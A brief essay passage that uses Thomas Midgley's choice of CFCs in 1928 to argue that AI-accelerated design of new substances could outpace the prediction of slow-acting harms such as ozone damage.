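Wider effects are even harder to predict, because they may take decades to appear and nobody can run the test twice. If Midgley had had an AI system in 1928 that could search every possible refrigerant, and had asked it for one that was cheap, didn't burn and wasn't poisonous, it might well have chosen CFCs too, only sooner. A system with a much better model of chemistry than his might have warned him about the ozone layer, but only if somebody had asked about the upper atmosphere or the system had checked it without being asked.

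Faster design could also make slow-acting harm harder to correct. If designers release ten times as many new substances each year, people will be using about ten times as many untested ones when the first harm appears. To prevent this, AI would have to improve predictions of harm as well as product design, but fast, automatic evaluators have so far helped mainly with design.
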